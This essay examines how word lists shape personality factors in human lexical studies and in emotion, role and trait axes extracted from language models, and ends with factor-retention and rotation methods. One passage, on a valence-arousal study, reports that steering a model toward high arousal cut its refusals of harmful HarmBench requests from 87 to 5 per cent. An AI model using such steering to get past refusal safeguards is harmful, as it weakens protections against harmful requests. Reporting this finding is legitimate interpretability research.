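In 2004 Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues compared lexical studies in seven languages, each with its own list of adjectives, and argued that six factors recur across languages. The extra factor was Honesty-Humility, which runs from *sincere* and *modest* to *sly*, *greedy* and *boastful*. Their model is called HEXACO, after Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, eXtraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience.

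HEXACO adds a factor to the Big Five and also moves some traits between factors. A quick temper belongs to low Emotional Stability in the Big Five but to low Agreeableness in HEXACO, which places sentimentality in Emotionality. Honesty-Humility includes some traits from the Big Five's Agreeableness factor. Agreeableness therefore covers somewhat different traits in the two models.

English lists had contained honesty words all along. Peabody and Goldberg's 57 scales included honest–dishonest, moral–immoral and fair–unfair. These formed a small factor when people judged what words meant, but in ratings of people they split between Agreeableness and Conscientiousness. Three scales out of 57 may have been too few to form a separate factor there. Whether honesty gets its own axis seems to depend on how many words for it are on the list and whether the analyst keeps a sixth factor.

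In *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, Saucier (2009) also argued for six factors, but he drew on studies that included a wider range of words. He no longer regarded the Big Five as the obvious standard and saw "a strong case for an alternative".

### Nouns for kinds of people

The roles in the Assistant Axis study, such as *ghost* and *engineer*, are nouns, which psychologists have mostly left out of their word lists. The closest human parallel is a list of type nouns, which name kinds of people, such as *hero*, *fool* and *cynic*. Saucier argued in 1997 for preferring adjectives because they describe both good and bad qualities, whereas people use type nouns to label others, and most type nouns name bad qualities.

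A 2003 factor analysis of English type nouns produced eight factors, including Social Unacceptability, Egocentrism, Attractiveness and Intellect. Some resemble factors from the adjective studies, but as a set they did not reproduce the Big Five. Changing the part of speech changed the structure, even though the nouns and adjectives come from the same language and describe the same sort of people.

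A list of roles for a language model is even further from a list of trait adjectives. *Engineer* and *tutor* are jobs, and a *ghost* isn't a living person. There was little reason to expect the Big Five to emerge from such a list, so their absence from the main role components is weak evidence about whether the model represents those traits.

### Block's argument

Jack Block made the best-known case against the Big Five in 1995. The part of it that concerns the list runs as follows:

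1. Cattell's own judgement shaped his variables.
2. Later researchers took over those variables, or a selection from them.
3. Studies that share their variables will tend to find the same factors, whether or not the variables represent personality well.
4. So the agreement among these studies is not independent evidence for five factors.

The uneven coverage of his list shows that the first premise is true. The second is true of the early studies, from Fiske's to Norman's in 1963.

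Norman's study also illustrates the third premise. He chose 20 of Cattell's variables, four for each factor, preferring those tied most clearly to one factor. Peabody and Goldberg point out that this leaves no variables between the factors, so the factors tend to stay in the same place in every later analysis of those variables. In their own data, sociable–unsociable was almost the same scale as warm–cold in judgements of meaning, with an average correlation of 0.84, but in ratings of people it correlated at 0.31 with warm–cold and 0.36 with bold–timid. Choosing variables as Norman did would tend to exclude a scale like this, which can shift an axis in either direction when it is included.

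Block's conclusion therefore holds for the early studies, but to show that the five factors come from Cattell's list, he would also need to show that lists made without it give different factors. Goldberg and Saucier replied the same year in "So What Do You Propose We Use Instead?" The most effective reply to Block is that later researchers had made new lists. Norman and Goldberg had gone back to the dictionary, and German and Czech teams had worked from dictionaries of their own languages. For the 1996 list, 25 raters chose 435 adjectives by familiarity, which Cutler and Condon describe as a response to worries about selection. All of these lists gave roughly the Big Five, although none consisted of Cattell's variables.

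But these lists still excluded most words for evaluations and moods, so Block's argument can be made about that rule instead of the choice of variables, and this version is harder to answer. Saucier partly answered it in 1997 when he relaxed the rule and still found the five factors. However, he found them among seven, so five was no longer the obvious number.

Block also objected to building a science on the vocabulary of novices. Saucier and Goldberg defended the use of everyday words, including in their chapter in *The Five-Factor Model of Personality* (1996). Their defence is a fair answer to this objection, but it doesn't help anyone decide which words to put on a list.

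Costa and McCrae replied separately and relied more on their work with other psychologists' questionnaires, which doesn't depend on Cattell's 35 variables. That evidence is weakest for the fifth factor, because they had added the Openness items themselves. When they used 80 adjective scales, most of the openness scales formed a separate factor from controlled intelligence in self-ratings by 434 adults, but the two loaded on the same factor in 738 peer ratings.

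### Which factors survive

Extraversion, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness still appear after almost every change to the word list. Saucier found them in studies of nine languages, including Hebrew, Hungarian and Filipino, regardless of how the words were chosen. They were also the only factors that replicated clearly in all three Big Seven studies, despite the poor sampling. In 2010 Boele de Raad and colleagues compared 14 lists of trait words from different languages and concluded that only these three factors replicate fully.

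These three factors also change little when analysts extract more factors. Cutler and Condon reanalysed the human ratings of the 435 adjectives and compared three rotated components with the usual five. The three had congruences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.94 with Agreeableness, Extraversion and Conscientiousness from the five-component solution. The exact traits each factor covers are less stable, as HEXACO's different version of Agreeableness shows.

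Emotional Stability appears on most lists, but its size depends heavily on how many words the researcher includes for it. In a Filipino study with 351 adjectives and 629 students, it seems to have split into two factors, one for self-assurance and one for irritability. Finding Intellect requires words for ability, and finding Attractiveness requires words for the impression a person makes. Honesty-Humility is a serious candidate for a sixth factor because it recurs across lists from several languages, but analysts who stop at five factors will miss it. Positive Valence has the weakest claim to being a factor, because it disappeared when the list had enough words for intellect and looks.

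Much of this evidence comes from European languages and from students. Saucier and Goldberg reviewed English and 12 other languages and found that some reproduce the Big Five better than others. A factor that reappears when the word list changes within that range of languages and people might not reappear outside it.

Broad factors also leave a lot out. In the ratings of 435 adjectives, five components explained 22.4 per cent of the variance. Some of the rest is error, but some comes from narrower traits. Cutler and Condon suggest that humour and aggression may fall outside the broad factors. In 2020, Saucier and Kathryn Iurino returned to the classic English adjective sets to look for a structure with many more dimensions. More dimensions can describe people in more detail, but narrower factors are likely to depend more on the exact words. When Saucier split his 239 dispositions and states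 into halves, the correlation between matching factors fell from 0.77 with three factors to 0.50 with ten.

### Trying the adjectives on written text

Recent studies have tested whether the old lists fit the way people write. Karl and Fischer (2026), in *Don't Pull Any Old Personality Taxonomy From the Shelf*, asked 317 students to describe themselves in about 500 words and fill in a Big Five questionnaire. The students then read a description of each factor and gave ten words for people high or low on it. Removing rare and ambiguous answers left 671 words, which Karl and Fischer compared with 405 adjectives from Goldberg's 1,710 that each clearly belonged to one factor.

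The two word lists shared only about 20 per cent of their terms. When Karl and Fischer scored each self-description by counting words from each list, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of just 0.28. A researcher who switched lists could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same student, even with the five factors fixed in advance.

The new list matched the questionnaire somewhat better than the old one. For words at the positive end of each factor, its scores correlated with the students' own ratings at 0.19 on average, compared with 0.12 for the old list. The difference was statistically significant only for Conscientiousness and Openness. Coverage alone might explain the advantage for Openness, because the old list had 22 words for that factor and the new one had 143. For words at the negative end, the two lists did about equally well.

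Karl and Fischer suggest that trait vocabulary has changed over forty years. It may have, but their lists also came from different sources, one from a dictionary and the other from students answering prompts. The students were about four times as likely to supply a word if it appeared in the researchers' description of the factor. Because the prompts were organised around the Big Five, the study can't show whether the students would have come up with five factors on their own.

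Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, let the groups vary. They used a language model to compute an embedding, a vector that represents a word's meaning, for each of 2,818 trait adjectives from the historical lists. They then used the K-means algorithm to sort the vectors by distance into six groups, and chose the number of groups by trial and error. The tightest group included *unlovable*, *unattractive*, *incompetent* and *unlikable*, which all have a negative prefix as well as a negative tone.

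Bouguettaya and Stuart compared these groups with a list of 50 common Big Five adjectives on a million Reddit comments. In most of the forums, a single one of the six groups accounted for more than 83 per cent of the adjectives, so the groups hardly distinguished one forum from another. The Big Five words distinguished the forums better. Words for Conscientiousness were most common in a forum about ADHD, at 15.5 per cent, and words for Neuroticism in one about marriage, at 19.1 per cent. They take this as support for the Big Five over a structure derived from word meanings alone.

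The comparison favours the Big Five because researchers had already chosen those 50 words to separate five traits. In a further test, which matched 300 questionnaire items to the nearest concept in each scheme, the two did nearly the same, with the Big Five scoring 0.312 and the six groups 0.308. K-means also differs from factor analysis, in which *kind* and *cruel* belong at opposite ends of one factor. K-means groups words by distance, so it will tend to separate the two if their vectors are far apart.

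Extraversion was missing when Bouguettaya and Stuart sorted the questionnaire items into five groups, although it is one of the three most durable factors in human ratings. Cutler and Condon found a component close to Extraversion when they applied principal component analysis to a language model's vectors for the 435 adjectives. The clustering method is therefore a more likely cause of its absence than the language.

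## What happens to a model's axes when the concepts or the texts change

Saucier kept the same raters and changed the list of words. Researchers who study language models can do the same, or they can keep the list and change the model or the texts. Emotions are the best example, because other teams have reused the 171 emotion words that Sofroniew and colleagues published in April 2026.

### Valence and arousal in Claude

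Sofroniew and colleagues drew up 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories for every combination of topic and emotion, 205,200 in all. They told Claude never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and setting. They ran the stories through Claude again and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the overall average and removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to explain half the variance there.

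The first principal component of the resulting vectors runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and explains about 26 per cent of the variance. The second separates serene or reflective emotions from angry or playful ones, and explains about 15 per cent. Psychologists who study emotion have long used two similar dimensions, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated someone feels). For the 45 words that also had human ratings from 1977, the first component correlated with rated valence at 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at 0.66.

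Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by this result and treated it as a sanity check. They expected that a much simpler model of word meanings might show a similar structure when applied to the same stories. They also noted that arousal was spread over the second and third components in proportions that varied by layer.

### The same list in another company's model

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. The original stories were not public, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the same prompt. Hollowell judged that 298 of a sample of 300 clearly depicted the right emotion.

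The results were close to the originals. The first two components explained 26.7 and 13.4 per cent of the variance and correlated with valence at 0.72 and with arousal at 0.67. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 45 words, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Both intervals contain the figures for Claude. Since Gemma's base version has had no post-training, the axes can't depend on training a model to be an assistant. But Hollowell used the same list and the same author for the stories, so the agreement is little evidence about whether the axes depend on either.

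Hollowell tried to rule out the stories as an explanation by checking whether emotions with similar vectors also become active at the same tokens in ordinary documents. Across all 14,535 pairs of emotions, the similarity of the vectors correlated at 0.907 with how closely their activity matched. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a vector's activity at a token is the token's position along that vector, so the activity of two vectors that point almost the same way must rise and fall together on any text. If the activations varied equally in all directions, the match would be perfect even for vectors with no connection to emotion.

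### Shorter lists

Hollowell's most useful test changed only the list of words and kept the model, the stories and the layer the same. When the analysis was rerun on the 45 rated words alone, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. Hollowell then drew random subsets of 27 words. In two thirds of them arousal moved off the second component, and its median correlation with that component fell from 0.67 to 0.43. The correlations for the middle half of the subsets ranged from 0.19 to 0.65.

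The variances help to explain why arousal is so fragile. In Gemma the second component explains 13.4 per cent of the variance and the third 11.6 per cent, so the analysis only narrowly prefers one direction to the other. Suppose that, in a shorter list, the words' positions along these two components happen to correlate at r, while the variances λ₂ and λ₃ stay the same. The new components are then the old ones turned by an angle θ, where

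tan 2θ = 2r√(λ₂λ₃) / (λ₂ − λ₃)

With 27 words, a chance correlation of 0.2 is common, and it turns the second component, arousal, by 35 degrees. The same correlation between arousal and the first component, valence, would turn valence by only 15 degrees, because valence is about twice as large as arousal.

The number 27 comes from *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which extracted vectors for 27 emotions from a public collection of labelled texts and reported that no single component captured arousal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but the best correlation for arousal was 0.54. Hollowell concludes that the length of the list explains the disagreement. The random subsets show that using only 27 words is enough to produce such a result, but Sun and colleagues also used different models and texts and took activations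 only from the last token, and any of these differences could have contributed.

Sun and colleagues still built an arousal axis by having the model rate each emotion label for arousal and fitting a weighted combination of components to those ratings. This raised the correlation to 0.87, but a flexible fit to 27 points can look better than it is. Across 44,728 single words, the axis correlated with human arousal ratings at only 0.23, compared with 0.71 for valence. Steering gives better support. Pushing the model towards high arousal cut its refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87 to 5 per cent, while random directions had no systematic effect. An axis can therefore have a large effect on behaviour even if no principal component matches it. Sun and colleagues suggest that refusals fell because words typical of refusing, such as "sorry", lie in a different part of the valence–arousal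 plane from words typical of complying, such as "sure".

The choice of layer also matters. Hollowell analysed all 46 of Gemma's layers and found valence on the first component throughout, though more weakly in the early layers. Arousal was consistently on the second component only from layer 27 onward. At layer 26, the second component's absolute correlation with arousal was only 0.41, but the best combination of the second and third components reached 0.71. The model had already separated excited emotions from calm ones, but no single component matched the distinction. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated because the result depends on both the number of words and the layer. This is the right conclusion about arousal as the second component, but there is much stronger evidence that Gemma represents arousal at all.

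The word list may also affect what valence looks like. When Hollowell sorted Gemma's vectors into ten clusters, 29 words fell into one of fear and overwhelm, 32 into one of low mood, and only eight into one of compassion and warmth. The vectors for *afraid*, *scared* and *frightened* are nearly the same, and *afraid* has a similarity of at least 0.98 to each of the other two. The unpleasant end of Gemma's first component consists of words like *terrified* and *hysterical*. If the list had fewer words for fear, that end might instead consist of words for gloom, and researchers would probably still call the component valence.

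Of the 171 words, 93 lie on the negative side of the first component, and Hollowell did ask whether this imbalance came from the list or the model. In a larger set of human ratings that covers 161 of the words, the ratings alone would put 101 on the negative side, compared with 88 in the model, so Hollowell concluded that the imbalance comes from the list. The counts support this, but Hollowell's formal test is less convincing. It looked for a negative lean in the residuals of a regression on human ratings, and the residuals of an ordinary regression average zero whatever the model does.

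### How much comes from the words in the stories

Before its first layer, a language model looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its embedding. The embedding of "bank" is the same in a story about rivers as in one about money. To find out how much of the emotion geometry exists before the model has processed any context, Hollowell averaged the embeddings of the tokens in each emotion's stories, which ignores word order, and then followed the same steps as before.

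Much of the structure at layer 31, the main layer in the study, was already present earlier in the model. The first two components explained 23.1 and 14.5 per cent of the variance, close to the figures at layer 31. *Afraid* and *scared* had a similarity of 0.96. The table of similarities between all the emotions matched the one at layer 31 at 0.88. Valence correlated with the first component at 0.48, two-thirds of its value at layer 31. But arousal correlated with the second component at only 0.18, compared with 0.67 at layer 31.

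Claude's stories avoid naming their emotions, so these results must come from the other words in them. Stories about a frightened character and a scared one presumably describe similar actions and feelings in similar words. The embeddings are a learned part of the model, but if an average of word vectors can recover half or more of an axis, finding that axis in another model is weak evidence that the two models process emotion in the same way. The axis may simply reflect the same vocabulary in both. Arousal is more interesting because Gemma's layers seem to build most of it, but it is also the axis that disappears when the list gets shorter.

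### Stories by different authors

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) kept the list of 171 emotions but changed who wrote the stories. Two small open models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories per emotion and then read both sets. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer.

| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
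|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Changing which model wrote the stories roughly doubled the correlation for arousal in one model and more than doubled it in the other, while changing which model read them moved it by 0.04 at most. Apertus also did better with Gemma's stories than with its own, so the models don't simply understand their own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and bodily detail, but they haven't checked. All these figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of at least 31 layers.

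Valence appears stable in the table only because the team searched every layer. When Gemma read the Apertus stories, the correlation between valence and the first component peaked before the middle of the network, fell almost to zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. A researcher who followed Sofroniew and colleagues and looked about two-thirds of the way through the model would probably have reported that Gemma had no valence axis. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed far less between layers, so the information about valence was probably still there. The first component now captured some other difference among the vectors, which had become larger than valence.

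### Stories, faces and scenes

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared more sources, including pictures, using three models that accept both text and images: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. For each model they extracted vectors from three sets of stories, two collections of photographs of faces, a set of synthetic portraits and a set of synthetic scenes, which gave 21 sets of vectors. Each set covered only six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The table gives the correlations with the 1977 ratings, averaged over the three models.

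| Source | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Stories by Qwen3-Max | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Stories by Qwen3-VL | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Face photographs (AffectNet) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Face photographs (RAF-DB) | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Synthetic portraits | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Synthetic scenes | 0.97 | 0.73 |

In 14 of the 21 sets, the first component correlated above 0.8 with at least one of two lists of human valence ratings. Only four sets passed that threshold for arousal. The threshold is weak with six emotions, because two unrelated lists of six numbers will correlate that strongly, positively or negatively, slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. Xing and colleagues use it only to describe their results.

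The four successes for arousal are also less impressive than they seem. Three of them, one from each model, come from RAF-DB, whose emotions are arranged unlike those of any other source. RAF-DB places disgust close to happiness and fear close to anger. When the team used Qwen3-VL's disgust vector to search the RAF-DB test photographs, only 8 per cent of the top 50 showed disgust, while 46 per cent showed happiness and 44 per cent a neutral face. So the source with the best arousal axis has one of the least convincing disgust vectors, and a good match on one component doesn't mean that the other relations among the emotions are right.

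Xing and colleagues also compared how all six emotions were arranged, by ranking the 15 distances between pairs and correlating the rankings. The median correlation was 0.95 between different models with the same source, and 0.66 between different sources with the same model. Two of the three models are related, because InternVL3.5 uses a language model from the Qwen family, but agreement was also high for Ministral-3, which isn't related to them. At least for these models, changing the source affected the geometry more than changing the model.

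Even choosing among stories written by the same model can change an axis. The team kept only the stories whose emotion Qwen3-VL identified correctly, which should be clearer examples, and extracted the vectors again. For the Qwen3-Max stories, the correlations with human arousal ratings rose from 0.25–0.30 to 0.77–0.83. For the Qwen3-VL stories, they fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. The filter also cut the number of stories per emotion from 1,200 to 188 for Qwen3-Max and 82 for Qwen3-VL, so part of the change may be noise.

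The texts or pictures used to make a vector can have a large influence on its exact direction but much less on its effect when used for steering. Within one model, the vectors for the same emotion from text and from images had similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet adding either kind to the model's activations while it processed a picture of a face shifted its interpretation towards the intended emotion, with similar effects.

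### Details of the procedure

Two teams can use the same words and the same model and still get different results. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) first kept the procedure fixed and had twelve small models read the same short passages about 21 emotions. For the ten models in five of the families, the tables of similarities between emotions matched well, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. The table for the sixth family's base model, Gemma-3 1B, had a correlation of only about 0.2 with every other model's table. Its activations nearly all point in the same direction, which makes similarities between them unreliable. Because all the models read the same passages, some of the agreement among the ten could come from vocabulary, as Hollowell's word embeddings suggest.

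Jeong then varied the procedure within a single model, and the agreement mostly disappeared. The correlation between emotion vectors from passages the model read and those from stories it wrote was only 0.09 for Mistral 7B and 0.36 for Llama 3.1 8B. When both sets of vectors came from the model's own stories, changing eight details of the method lowered the correlation to 0.02 or 0.03 in both models. These details included the number of prompts, the token and layer from which to take activations, and how to centre and scale the vectors.

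Much of this is more likely to be noise than evidence that small technical choices determine the whole geometry. In one version of the procedure, Jeong had the model write ten stories per emotion from each of five templates, always choosing the most probable next token. This method produces the same story each time the prompt is the same, so the 50 stories per emotion may include only five different ones. Jeong also took the activation from a single token in the middle of each story, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over most of the tokens in 1,200 stories.

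Results on numerical precision support the same conclusion. When Jeong stored the models' numbers with 8 bits instead of 16 and kept everything else the same, the correlation between the two results was 0.22 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. Rounding can change which word a model writes next, after which the two versions write different stories. Hollowell made a milder change in precision and used the same 40 stories per emotion both times, and the vectors had an average similarity above 0.999. Before attributing a difference between studies to the models, researchers should check that each study's results would hold on a fresh set of texts.

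### First components from different lists

All the lists so far contained emotions, and their first component was usually valence. Other kinds of list give other first components. One very short list in the table comes from *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026). Usman gave a small Qwen model impossible coding tasks, followed up with messages in different emotional tones, and measured how each tone changed the activations compared with a calm message.

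| List | Model | Source of the vectors | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 roles (Lu and colleagues) | Gemma 2, Qwen 3, Llama 3.3 | Answers in character | Bohemians, tricksters and ghosts to engineers and evaluators |
| 240 traits (Lu and colleagues) | The same three | Answers that show a trait minus answers that suppress it | Mercurial or petty to methodical or diplomatic |
| 385 character scales (Geng and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Answers as characters from each pole | Intellectual competence |
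| 171 emotions (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude's stories | Fear and panic to joy and optimism |
| 171 emotions (Hollowell) | Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude's stories | *Terrified* and *hysterical* to *optimistic* and *kind* |
| 6 emotions (Xing and colleagues) | Three vision-language models | Stories, faces and scenes | Usually unpleasant to pleasant |
| 7 tones of message (Usman) | Qwen 3.5 0.8B | The model's replies | Pressure, threat and shame to curiosity and encouragement |

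The table suggests that the first component depends on the list of concepts, but does not prove it, because most rows also differ from one another in the model, the texts and the method. Gemma 2 27B appears three times, with a different first component for roles, traits and emotions. But the emotion study used the base version and stories by Claude, while the other two used the post-trained version and its own answers.

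Several of the components in the table might instead be versions of a single evaluative factor that looks different in each vocabulary, since *methodical*, *competent*, *joyful* and *encouraging* are all compliments. The roles fit this reading less well, because a bohemian is not obviously worse than an evaluator. Researchers can't tell whether the reading is right from the names they gave the components, and they can't directly measure the angles between the vectors, which come from different models and layers.

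The shares of variance are also hard to compare, because they depend on the number of vectors. The first component explains 59.5 per cent of the variance for Usman's seven vectors and 26 per cent for Claude's 171 emotions. Seven vectors can have at most six components after centring, so an even split would give each component 17 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for 171 emotions.

A controlled experiment would change only the list of concepts. A researcher could have one model answer the same questions under instructions that differ only in the item, such as "You are a ghost", "You are methodical" or "You are afraid", and take all the vectors from one layer. The lists of roles, traits and emotions would be the same length, perhaps 100 items each. Goldberg's 100 markers would make a good fourth list because they cover the five factors equally. Since all the vectors would lie in the same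 space, the researcher could directly measure the angle between the first components of any two lists.

The lists would differ somewhat by chance, so the researcher should also split each one at random and compare the halves, as Saucier did with his adjectives. If the first components from two halves of the role list were 15 degrees apart, while those from roles and emotions were 70 degrees apart, that would show that the kind of item determines which axis comes first. If the lists differed no more than the halves did, the first component would have to come from the model or from the questions, and the researcher could find out which by trying a second set of questions.

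## How many axes there are and which way they point

Two researchers with the same list, model and texts can still report different axes, because each has to decide how many components or factors to keep and whether to rotate them. Psychologists have several rules for choosing the number and have long argued about rotation.

### Rules for the number of axes

The rules start from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. For p words, there are p eigenvalues that add up to p, so their average is 1. The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component explains more variance than a single word. Armstrong's fictional Tom Swift used this rule to analyze his metal blocks. But in any finite sample, chance pushes some eigenvalues above 1 even when the words are unrelated, so the rule regularly keeps too many components, as *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor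 Retention* explains.

Cattell's scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The analyst looks for an elbow, where a steep drop gives way to a gentle slope, and keeps the components before it. Dobriban calls this a subjective rule. Many plots have two plausible elbows or none.

John Horn's parallel analysis replaces the analyst's eye with a comparison:

1. Generate a table of random numbers with as many variables and observations as the real one.
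2. Compute the eigenvalues of its correlation matrix, and repeat the process a few hundred times.
3. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the largest random ones, the second with the second, and so on. Stop at the first real eigenvalue that doesn't exceed the average, or the 95th percentile, of its random counterparts.

Horn's parallel analysis usually does best on simulated data. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* simulated tests taken by 200 people, with four true factors. With principal components, the Kaiser rule kept too many factors. The scree test mostly gave four but varied a lot between data sets, and parallel analysis was usually right. Even so, parallel analysis doesn't give a unique answer. *Risky Business*, a study of survey data, reports that comparisons haven't settled whether to use the average or the 95th percentile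 as the cutoff. The random tables also contain no factors, so strictly they test only whether there is at least one. Caron (2025), in *A Comparison of the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test to Other Stopping Rules*, still describes "a plethora of techniques" for choosing the number of factors.

### How many observations a vector contains

Parallel analysis needs to know the number of observations, N. For purely random data with p variables, the largest eigenvalue is close to

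(1 + √(p/N))²

With 134 uncorrelated variables, the largest eigenvalue expected by chance is about 3.8 for 150 observations, 1.7 for 1,528 and 1.2 for 20,000. An eigenvalue of 2 from real data would therefore exceed the chance level with 1,528 observations but not with 150.

In a psychologist's study, N is the number of people rated, but a set of concept vectors has no equivalent number. If the words are the variables, the observations would have to be the vectors' coordinates, which are not independent draws from a population. An engineer decides how many coordinates a model has, and many of them carry overlapping information.

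In a project from September 2026, researchers trained 134 adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, each meant to make the model express one trait. The traits were Goldberg's 100 markers and 34 adjectives from the longer list that Condon and colleagues compiled. For each trait, another model wrote pairs of answers to the same 445 prompts, one as a character with the trait and one as a character with the opposite trait, and the researchers trained Qwen to prefer the first. They then computed the cosine similarity between every two adapters and factor-analysed the 134 × 134 table as if it held correlations between ratings.

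The results are on a public website, Personality in weight space, and in the persona-curvature wiki (2026), a notebook that Claude compiled from the project's files. The notebook includes a draft blog post, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), which still has gaps for unfinished experiments. There seems to be no published paper yet, so the numbers may change.

Each adapter's weight changes form a vector of about 81 million numbers. If every number counted as an observation, the largest random eigenvalue would be about 1.003, so parallel analysis would keep about as many factors as the Kaiser rule, which keeps 16 or 18 here, depending on whether the analyst subtracts the average adapter first. The researchers instead tried six smaller observation counts, and the persona-curvature wiki's *Factor analysis of the adapter Gram* reports the following results.

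| Assumed number of observations | Factors retained, average adapter subtracted | Factors retained, average adapter not subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5 | 5 |
| 300 | 6 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,528 | 9 | 9 |
| 5,809 | 12 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 14 | 13 |

A common variant of the test uses only the variance that each trait shares with the others. When the average adapter isn't subtracted, this variant retains between 4 and 32 factors. An earlier set of adapters gave an estimate of 1,528 to 5,809, and the project uses the lower end as its reference figure. The scree plot doesn't settle the number of factors either. With the average adapter subtracted, the first six eigenvalues are 16.6, 14.3, 6.5, 5.0, 3.4 and 2.8, and the steepest drop comes after the second.

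The researchers extracted five factors to compare them with the Big Five, and they acknowledge on the website that this was a choice. Five is the right number only if the 134 vectors, each containing 81 million numbers, are equivalent to about 150 observations.

One of the project's controls offers a way round this problem. The team retrained adapters for the 100 markers after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs, so that the adapters learned nothing coherent. The persona-curvature wiki's *Factor analysis of the null arms* (2026) reports that parallel analysis retains no factors from these adapters at any of the assumed sample sizes up to 5,809, but retains ten at 20,000. Since these adapters should have no factors in common, 20,000 is too large.

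Researchers could also compare the real eigenvalues with those of the shuffled adapters instead of those from random numbers, which doesn't require a sample size. This is a better test because the shuffled adapters went through the same training as the real ones and contain the same kind of noise. When the project did this for principal components, 11 real eigenvalues were larger than their shuffled counterparts.

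### Turning the axes

Once the number of factors is fixed, their direction is still open. In the factor model x = Λf + e, the loadings Λ and the factor values f appear only as a product. For any invertible matrix R,

Λf = (ΛR)(R⁻¹f)

An analyst can replace the loadings Λ with ΛR and the factors f with R⁻¹f, where R is any invertible matrix. The model will predict exactly the same ratings, so the two versions fit the data equally well. If R is a rotation, the new factors are uncorrelated whenever the old ones were.

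This table shows hypothetical loadings for four words on two factors, good versus bad and active versus passive. The middle columns give the original loadings, and the last two give the loadings after a 45-degree rotation of the axes.

| Word | Good–bad | Active–passive | First turned axis | Second turned axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enthusiastic | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0 |
| serene | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.85 |
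| aggressive | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.85 |
| apathetic | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.85 | 0 |

The first turned axis is the sum of the two original axes divided by √2, and the second is their difference divided by √2. Someone who saw only the last two columns would call the axes enthusiasm and gentleness, and might report that people don't differ on any general dimension of goodness. Both pairs of axes imply the same correlations. For *serene* and *aggressive*, the original axes give 0.6 × (−0.6) + (−0.6) × 0.6 = −0.72, and the turned axes give 0.85 × (−0.85), which is also −0.72.

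Psychologists usually choose the rotation that makes the loadings easiest to read. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, keeps the axes at right angles and maximises the variance of the squared loadings on each factor, added up over the factors:

V = Σₖ [ (1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ⁴ − ((1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ²)² ]

Here λⱼₖ is the loading of word j on factor k. The sum is large when each factor has some high loadings and many near zero. In the example, the original axes score 0 because every squared loading is 0.36. The turned axes, enthusiasm and gentleness, score 0.26, so varimax selects them.

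Principal component analysis can't distinguish between the two pairs, because all the directions in this plane explain the same variance. Adding the word *likeable*, which loads 0.8 on good–bad and 0 on active–passive, makes good–bad the first component. Its eigenvalue is then about 2.4, compared with 1.7 for active–passive. Varimax still gives enthusiasm and gentleness. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) notes in a factor analysis of language-model test scores that principal component analysis gives unique loadings, apart from their signs. The loadings are unique because each component must explain as much variance as possible, and in this example a single word determines which direction does that.

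Oblimin also favours simple loadings but lets the factors correlate. In its simplest form, it minimises the sum of λⱼₖ²λⱼₘ² over all words j and all pairs of factors k and m, which is small when few words load on more than one factor. A further parameter controls how strongly the factors may correlate. The adapter project used the simplest form, where this parameter is zero. *Temporal Functional Factor Analysis of Brain Connectivity* (2025) explains that more negative values make the factors less correlated.

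Researchers may name the dimensions of the same data differently depending on the rotation they use. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) applied two oblique rotations to one set of benchmark results to find tests that could each anchor one dimension. Both rotations yielded MATH, but the other three tests were IFEval, ARC and GPQA under one rotation and TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and MuSR under the other.

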